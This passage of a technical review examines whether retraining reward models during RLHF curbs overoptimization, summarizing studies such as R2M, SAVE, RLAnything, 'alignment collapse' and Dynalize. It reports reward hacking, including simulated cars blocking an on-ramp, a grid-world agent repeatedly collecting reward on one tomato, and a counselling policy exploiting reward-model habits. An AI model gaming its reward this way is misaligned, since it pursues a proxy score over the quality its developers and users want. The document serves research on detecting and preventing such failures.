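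The GPT-4 evaluation was more favourable to fresh labels. On 100 prompts, with ties counted as half a win, the policy trained on fresh gold labels scored about 65% against offline DPO, while multi-step RSO, which used a fixed proxy, scored 57%. The fixed proxy therefore produced only about half of the gain over 50%. The 8-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, so the two evaluations don't clearly conflict. The methods also chose their pairs differently, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the labels alone.

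The proxy was also trained on far more data than Wolf and colleagues' static reward model. A fixed proxy trained on as few labels as theirs would probably not have come as close to the result with fresh labels.

Xiong and colleagues show the gains per round only in graphs. Each of the three rounds improved the gold score at a given KL distance, but the average response length also grew from 161 to 243 and then 263. They acknowledge that longer responses may account for part of the gain. This is more of a concern because their gold model, UltraRM-13B, supplied both the labels and the final scores, and Dong and colleagues measured a length bias in it a few months later. In a larger run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose each round, ending at 24.2%, compared with 30.5% without the adjustment.

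*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, compared online and offline methods in experiments on overoptimization and found a clear advantage for online training. The researchers then tested possible explanations and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the difference by itself. They concluded that sampling from the current policy is pivotal.

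In the same study, offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing responses, while online training did the reverse. A policy can therefore become a better implicit reward model without writing better responses, so the accuracy of a refitted implicit reward is a poor measure of how much a training round improved the policy's responses. The study's conclusion is about where the policy's training responses should come from, not whether the reward model should be updated.

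Refreshing the preference pairs did not stop gold ratings from falling late in Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs. Several methods published in 2026 instead update the reward model during reinforcement learning.

### Reward models trained on their own scores

Two of these methods use no new labels from people or another judge. Both work with algorithms such as GRPO and RLOO, which sample several responses to a prompt and reward each by how its score compares with the others.

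*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called R2M. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in each group over the lowest-scoring one. A second loss term encourages the reward model to distinguish more sharply between responses in the same group. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations produced as the policy processes a response. R2M trains only the small components that read these states and output the score, and keeps the reward model's underlying language model frozen.

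The experiments include a fully frozen reward model, one given further offline training, and one whose scoring head is retrained on its own rankings without the hidden states. These are the results with GRPO, using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for chat and ordinary win rates for summarization:

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
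| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Further offline training | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring head retrained | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Full R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Retraining the head alone helped slightly on chat but lowered the summarization score by 8 points. Results with RLOO followed the same pattern. The paper's discussion describes head-only retraining as an improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that is true only on chat. Full R2M did better in every comparison, so the hidden states seem to matter more than the retraining. When Huang and colleagues replaced those states with random noise in the Llama chat run, the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model.

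A separate language model judges AlpacaEval 2, so the reward model wasn't grading the policy it trained. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. But the R2M policies moved further from the reference policy in KL than those trained with a frozen reward model. R2M's training could contribute to this, because the reward model learns from its own highest and lowest scores, which always pushes it to move them further apart. RLOO doesn't rescale the scores, so a wider gap weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Training with a frozen reward model and a weaker KL penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

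*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that adds a component to predict the average score for each prompt and trains the reward model to score responses above that average still higher and those below it still lower. This avoids forcing a preference between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In one example, two correct answers to the same question scored 7.5 and 7.7, and the predicted average was 5.4. Pairing the highest with the lowest would have labelled one correct answer as worse, whereas SAVE treated both as good.

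At first, SAVE ignores responses within about 1.1 points of the predicted average, because their labels are the least reliable. This threshold falls to zero halfway through training. The filter doesn't remove wrong labels that are far from the average, so if the reward model greatly overrates a flattering answer, SAVE will train it to rate that answer even higher. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't rule this out, because it gives conditions under which policy updates produce responses that are harder for the reward model, but measures difficulty using the reward model's own labels.

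The initial reward model, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks, and further training on offline preference pairs raised this to 76.4%. SAVE reached 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one. When the researchers froze the policy but kept updating the reward model on its responses, the averages were 76.4% and 76.5%. Letting the policy change therefore added 0.3 points with the first policy and 0.8 with the stronger one.

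Even the larger difference is uncertain. About two thirds of it came from a single benchmark, JudgeBench, and changing the reinforcement learning algorithm also moved the average by up to 0.8 points. The benchmarks don't depend on the reward model's own labels, but they use fixed sets of responses, so they can't show whether the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses.

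The researchers also compared the resulting policies, with GPT-4.1 mini as an independent judge. SAVE raised the weaker policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.3% with a frozen reward model to 17.9%, and the stronger policy's from 51.7% to 53.3%. On Arena-Hard, the weaker policy stayed at 2.2% and the stronger one rose from 30.2% to 33.5%. The weaker policy's ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6%, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

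Training a fresh policy with the finished reward model worked better than training both together, with a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% compared with 20.2%. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from the SFT policy works better than continuing to train the current one, although here the reward model had learned from its own labels.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also ran R2M, which added 1.1 and 0.3 points to the length-controlled win rates of the two policies, less than the 3.1 and 6.1 points in the original GRPO experiments. This isn't a close replication, because the reward models, judges and one of the policies differed, but the smaller gains suggest that R2M's benefit depends heavily on the setup.

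### Reward models trained on task outcomes

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model an outside signal, which is a program's check of whether the policy succeeded. The policies operate a computer, play text-based household games or write code. Such a check isn't available for most open-ended chat.

In the computer and game tasks, the reward model judges each step three times, giving +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The step's reward is the final outcome (+1 for success, −1 for failure) plus the average of the three judgments. Each judgment then earns the step's reward multiplied by its own value. Suppose two judgments approve a step and one rejects it. If the task succeeds, the step's reward is 1 + 1/3, so the approvals earn 1.33 and the rejection earns −1.33. If the task fails, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3, so the approvals earn −0.67 and the rejection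 earns 0.67, even though most of the judgments approved the step. For coding, the reward model learns to write tests that correct programs pass and faulty programs fail.

The experiments include policies trained with a fixed reward model and with an updated one, before adding a third component that adjusts the difficulty of the tasks:

| Task | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
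| Computer use, familiar categories | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Computer use, new categories | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Text games, familiar tasks | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Text games, new tasks | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Coding, LiveBench | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| Coding, CodeContests | 25.8% | 26.5% |

The updated reward model did better on every row, and task checkers measured the success rates independently of it. But most of the differences are small. The gain on familiar computer tasks is about three of 230 tasks, and the largest gain, on familiar games, is about six of 140. The abstract's improvements are much larger, such as 18.7 points on new text games, because they compare the complete system with the model before any training. Updating the reward model accounts for 2.5 of those points.

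The reward models sometimes improved far more than the policies. On LiveBench, the share of generated tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, while the policy's coding accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. In the computer and game tasks, the policy's reward included the verified outcome whether or not the reward model was updated, which limited both the harm from a poor reward model and the benefit from a better one.

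Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained policies using only the step judgments of an already updated reward model. These policies did better than ones trained only on verified outcomes. The reward model had learned from verified outcomes, so the result doesn't mean the model could have improved without them.

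## When retraining leaves the gap open or widens it

A reward model retrained on the policy's responses learns only about the kinds of response the policy currently writes. Fresh samples expose the errors the policy is exploiting now, but they may reveal little about better responses of other kinds. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can leave a policy stuck in a poor position despite further retraining. Three other studies found retrained or repaired reward models that failed when a new policy trained against them, when training ran for longer, or when new comparisons arrived.

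### How a policy can settle where its reward model is wrong

Because the policy supplies the reward model's next training data, every change to the policy also changes the reward model that will score it later. Ordinary policy gradients, including PPO's, treat the reward model as fixed and move the policy toward whatever it currently scores highly, including responses it overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved, and the new reward model may overrate something else nearby. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure to reach a good policy "alignment collapse".

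They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. The policy is the leader, and the reward model follows by fitting the policy's responses as closely as it can. A policy that anticipated the retraining would maximize an effective reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The first term is the ordinary proxy score. The second, the steering term, is the dot product of two vectors, I(x, y) and g, which are both directions of change in the reward model's parameters. I(x, y) is the direction the parameters would move if response y counted slightly more in retraining, and g is the direction that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The steering term is therefore positive if giving the response more weight would raise the policy's average score, and negative if it would lower it.

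Gauthier and colleagues approximate this term by how much training on a response would change that response's own score. If U(x, y) is true quality and the reward model minimizes squared error, the approximation is

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

The last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. A response that scores 7 but should score 4 receives a penalty of three times that sensitivity, and an underrated response receives a bonus. This gives the policy an incentive to avoid responses whose scores retraining would lower.

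An invented example shows how ordinary retraining can get stuck. Suppose a response's quality is 6y − y², where y is its length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 9 when y = 3. The reward model scores a response as wy, where w is its only parameter, so it can't represent this peak. A penalty of 0.1y² discourages long responses. The policy moves in small steps, and after each step the reward model retrains on responses of the current length.

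The policy settles at y = 5. True quality there is 5, so retraining sets w to 1, which gives the right score. With w = 1, the policy maximizes y − 0.1y², which peaks at y = 5, so it stays there. The proxy–gold gap is zero, yet quality is 4 points below the best possible. The reward model scores the policy's current responses correctly but misjudges the alternatives. It predicts that cutting 100 words would lower quality from 5 to 4, when the cut would raise it to 8.

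A policy optimized to account for the retraining would do much better. In this example, the retrained score always equals true quality at the policy's length, so the policy could raise its later score only by raising its true quality. It would maximize 6y − y² − 0.1y² and settle at a length of about 2.7, with a quality of 8.9.

A static reward model would do far worse than either. If it had trained only on responses of length 1, w would be 5, and the policy would move toward a length of 25, where quality is −475. Ordinary retraining can therefore stop well short of the best policy and still recover nearly all of the quality lost with a static reward model.

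The example also shows that this trap can occur with accurate labels. Gauthier and colleagues write that feedback on exploited responses reinforces the reward model's errors, but in their model the labels reflect true quality. These labels correct the scores of the responses they cover, and the lasting errors come from how the reward model generalizes to other responses.

Anticipating the retraining isn't automatically safe either. The steering term favours any response that raises the policy's later scores, whether or not the increase is warranted. It leads to better responses only to the extent that retraining makes the scores accurate.

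### The simulation and its ablations

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea with a policy that picks points in a ten-dimensional space. The true utility had a single sharp peak of height 10, and the reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps and supplied five new labelled samples. The reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples, so each sample dropped out of its training data after ten iterations.

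With ordinary retraining, the policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, it ended close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds. But the correction contained the true utility U, so it gave the policy direct access to the true reward, while ordinary retraining gave it only proxy scores. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of anticipating retraining from that of the extra information.

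The ablations are more useful for judging ordinary retraining because they omit the correction. Enlarging the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely prevented the collapse, even though the model trained on only the latest 50 samples. With the original small network, buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping every sample did, and the policy came close to the peak.

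A buffer of 500 samples covers only the latest 100 iterations, or 2.5% of the run. The full history reached 20,000 samples by the end. The small network evidently had enough capacity to guide the policy near the peak when it could train on all of them. It failed when low capacity was combined with recent, narrow data. This agrees with the four-round language-model simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which pooling comparisons from every round worked best.

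The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but Gauthier and colleagues measured the loss at 81 points during training and found that it curved downward in at least one direction every time. Their simple approximation to the steering term still pointed in nearly the same direction as a more elaborate one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simple approximation, but both calculations rely on the same theory, so their agreement doesn't confirm that either predicts the effect of retraining.

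### The Llama experiment

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, which generated eight responses of up to 32 tokens for each of 500 prompts. In ordinary retraining, the policy trained on the response with the highest proxy score, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and a reference response.

Two other runs corrected the proxy score when choosing the response. One used the simulated labeller's preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrated each candidate. The other needed no extra labels and estimated the error from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update. If the update lowered the score for a kind of response, the reward model was probably overrating it. This estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidates.

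A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the finished policies on the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers:

| Correction | Wins over ordinary retraining | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses changes in the reward model's scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

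The second result is fragile. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both tests account only for variation between prompts. Each policy came from a single training run with the same random seed, so the tests can't show whether another run would rank the policies in the same order.

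The first result is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but the simulated labeller makes it hard to interpret. The labeller was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it rated each response by how well it could predict the words. The correction that used its preferences therefore favoured text the starting policy was likely to write. This resembles a KL penalty, which the ordinary run did not use when selecting responses. Some of the 63.2% may come from staying closer to the starting policy, which an ordinary KL penalty could have achieved.

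The reward model was also more limited than production reward models, which usually have far more trainable weights. Gauthier and colleagues froze its underlying language model and trained only the final layer, so retraining could reweight existing features but not create new ones. If the frozen model had no feature that distinguished a sound explanation from a plausible false one, more comparisons wouldn't have added it. Freezing brings the experiment closer to the theory, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex when only a final linear layer is trained, but it also recreates the low capacity that made collapse likely in the simulation.

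None of these experiments, in simulation or with Llama, includes a policy trained against a static reward model, so the results show that ordinary retraining can be improved but not that it is worse than no retraining. The Llama test also doesn't report a proxy–gold gap, so it can't show that ordinary retraining widened one.

### Reward models that can't train a new policy

Retraining can also produce a good policy but a poor reward model. The usual tests miss this because they evaluate only the policy that trained alongside the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy against it from random initial weights, and measured the new policy's true reward.

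McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward by running. The original policy trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total while a program that knew the true reward labelled pairs of clips. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so a longer run meant more policy training between batches of labels. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies against each one.

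More training between labels helped the original policy but hurt new ones, probably because it changed the mix of clips being compared. In an 8-million-step run, the original policy soon became competent, so most comparisons were between two good clips, whereas a 1-million-step run produced clips of every quality. A new policy starts out performing badly, and a reward model that has seen few bad clips may not be able to help it improve.

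The reward model can therefore become more useful for one policy and less useful for another during the same run. Measuring the gap on the current policy's responses would not reveal this. McKinney and colleagues accept that the failure may not matter to a developer who keeps only the policy, but it matters to one who wants to reuse the reward model, for example with a larger policy or a different training algorithm.

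The finding has limits. More policy training between labels did not significantly worsen the problem in small grid worlds. HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly a linear function of the robot's observations and actions. A new language-model policy would normally start from an SFT model that already writes sensible responses, so its reward model doesn't have to guide it from random behavior.

Averaging several reward models also improved the results in one grid world, where the agent earned reward for staying in an inner room. The original policies rarely left the room, so the reward models had little data from outside and sometimes gave outside squares very high scores by accident. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When five reward models were averaged, every new policy did at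 least as well as the original. Averaging reduced the accidental high scores because the five models rarely made the same mistake. The original policies performed about the same either way, so testing only those policies would not have shown the benefit.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later repeated this test on hand-written reward functions that were then corrected with preferences. It used four simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, merging traffic onto a highway, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. Each hand-written reward had a known flaw. The traffic reward, for example, measured average speed, so self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway.

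In each round, the repair method trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, and learned a correction from the simulated preferences. Where the hand-written reward had ranked a pair of behaviors wrongly, the method was designed to lower the reward of the worse one rather than raise the reward of the better one. This suits a reward whose errors are mostly overestimates.

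New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds reached near-optimal true reward in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Running PPO for longer than during repair improved the pandemic policy and did not harm the traffic policy, but much longer training eventually made the insulin policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training any new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during repair.

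The repair procedure may explain why new policies did so well here. In these three tasks, every round restarted the policy from the reference policy's weights, and every comparison paired a trajectory from that policy with one from the reference policy. The reward model's training data therefore covered both the start and the end of policy training, whereas the data in the longest HalfCheetah runs mostly covered the end. The new policies probably also started from the reference weights, which would be an easier test than starting from random weights.

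The same study includes an ordinary online RLHF baseline, which learned a reward from preferences without the hand-written starting point. After each batch, it trained an ensemble of five new reward models on all the comparisons so far, then chose new pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most. It had several features that help elsewhere, including pooled data and multiple reward models, but its true reward still rose and fell as it collected more labels.

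The grid world shows why. Watering a tomato earns true reward only on the first visit. After about 1,800 comparisons, the data contained many pairs in which the better trajectory had visited more tomato squares. The reward models learned to reward every moment on a tomato square, and the next policy stayed on one tomato and collected that reward repeatedly. This mistake could occur even if every label were correct, because the learned reward and the true reward rank most of the observed pairs the same way. Once the policy exploits the difference between them, new comparisons can expose it, which is consistent with the later recovery.

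These swings are the clearest evidence here that another round of retraining can make true performance worse, at least temporarily. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the other methods could eventually match their own with enough preferences, but that unstable performance makes those methods impractical without a way to measure true reward.

The repair method was steadier in three of the four tasks. With nine seeds, it significantly outperformed every baseline in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no baseline significantly outperformed it after labelling began. But it depends on an informative starting reward. When the researchers replaced the hand-written reward in the grid world with a random one, the method did not reach near-optimal performance.

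### Retraining on flaws that developers already know

A developer who has found specific flaws can build comparisons that target them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a 35-billion-parameter policy that acts as a counsellor. Its reward model had trained on about 30,000 comparisons derived from psychologists' annotations. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

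With that reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end of training, while the proxy score kept rising. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's latest responses, looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, and describes it. A second language model checks every later response for the listed habits, and each one found lowers the response's reward by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have achieved 0.30 of that 0.45-point advantage, if the developer could have identified the peak.

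Baldo and colleagues then tested whether retraining could remove the need for penalties. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses generated during training. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the listed habits and scored in the reward model's top quarter, while the rejected response showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model.

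The MindEval score of a policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model again produced better results than the reward model alone, although the size of the gain appears only in a graph. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so test accuracy was not useful for predicting the decline with either model.

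Retraining the reward model apparently left some of the targeted flaws in place. With the new reward model, Dynalize found 15 bad habits. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the original 20, but the two lists overlap more than that suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name, and both include restating the patient's words before asking a question and offering a menu of possible answers.

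Many of the original penalties were for padding and over-explaining, but one of the new habits is nearly the opposite, replying with a single word or fragment such as "Night." The new pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate short replies. This is a small example of how a policy can alternate between opposite habits when retraining doesn't settle at a stable point.

The experiment is a narrow test of retraining. A fixed rule, not psychologists, labelled the new pairs, and it used the old reward model to determine which responses were good. Any flaw that the old reward model rewarded and Dynalize had not listed could therefore appear in the preferred responses. The reward model was also retrained only once, and the main comparison has one run per method. New judgments from psychologists might have worked better. Still, the targeted comparisons, half as many as in the original dataset,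 did not prevent overoptimization, so one corrective batch may not be enough.

### Where these failures are most likely

Limited capacity, narrow recent data and long policy training recur across these studies, but no single one explains every failure. Narrow recent data, for example, doesn't explain the failures of the counselling reward model, which was retrained on its whole dataset, or the grid-world baseline, which pooled all its comparisons. Keeping old data protects against forgetting, but it doesn't add missing comparisons. The grid-world baseline lacked comparisons that separated returning to a tomato from watering a new one.

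The conditions also make one another worse. A small reward model can't fit the whole range of responses accurately, so its accuracy depends heavily on which ones it was trained on. If those are all recent, it will be least reliable on the responses a better policy might produce. Training the policy for longer then gives it more time to move beyond the responses that labellers compared. Continuing from an already overoptimized policy narrows the data further, which may be part of why such policies failed to recover in the four-round simulation.

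A developer can test for two of these problems without retraining the reward model. First, they can freeze the latest reward model and train a new policy against it, starting from the SFT policy, as McKinney and colleagues did from random weights. Second, they can train that policy well past the usual stopping point. In both tests, people or a judge not used in training should compare responses from several checkpoints. If quality falls while the proxy score rises, the reward model is reliable only for shorter training or for the policy that supplied its data.
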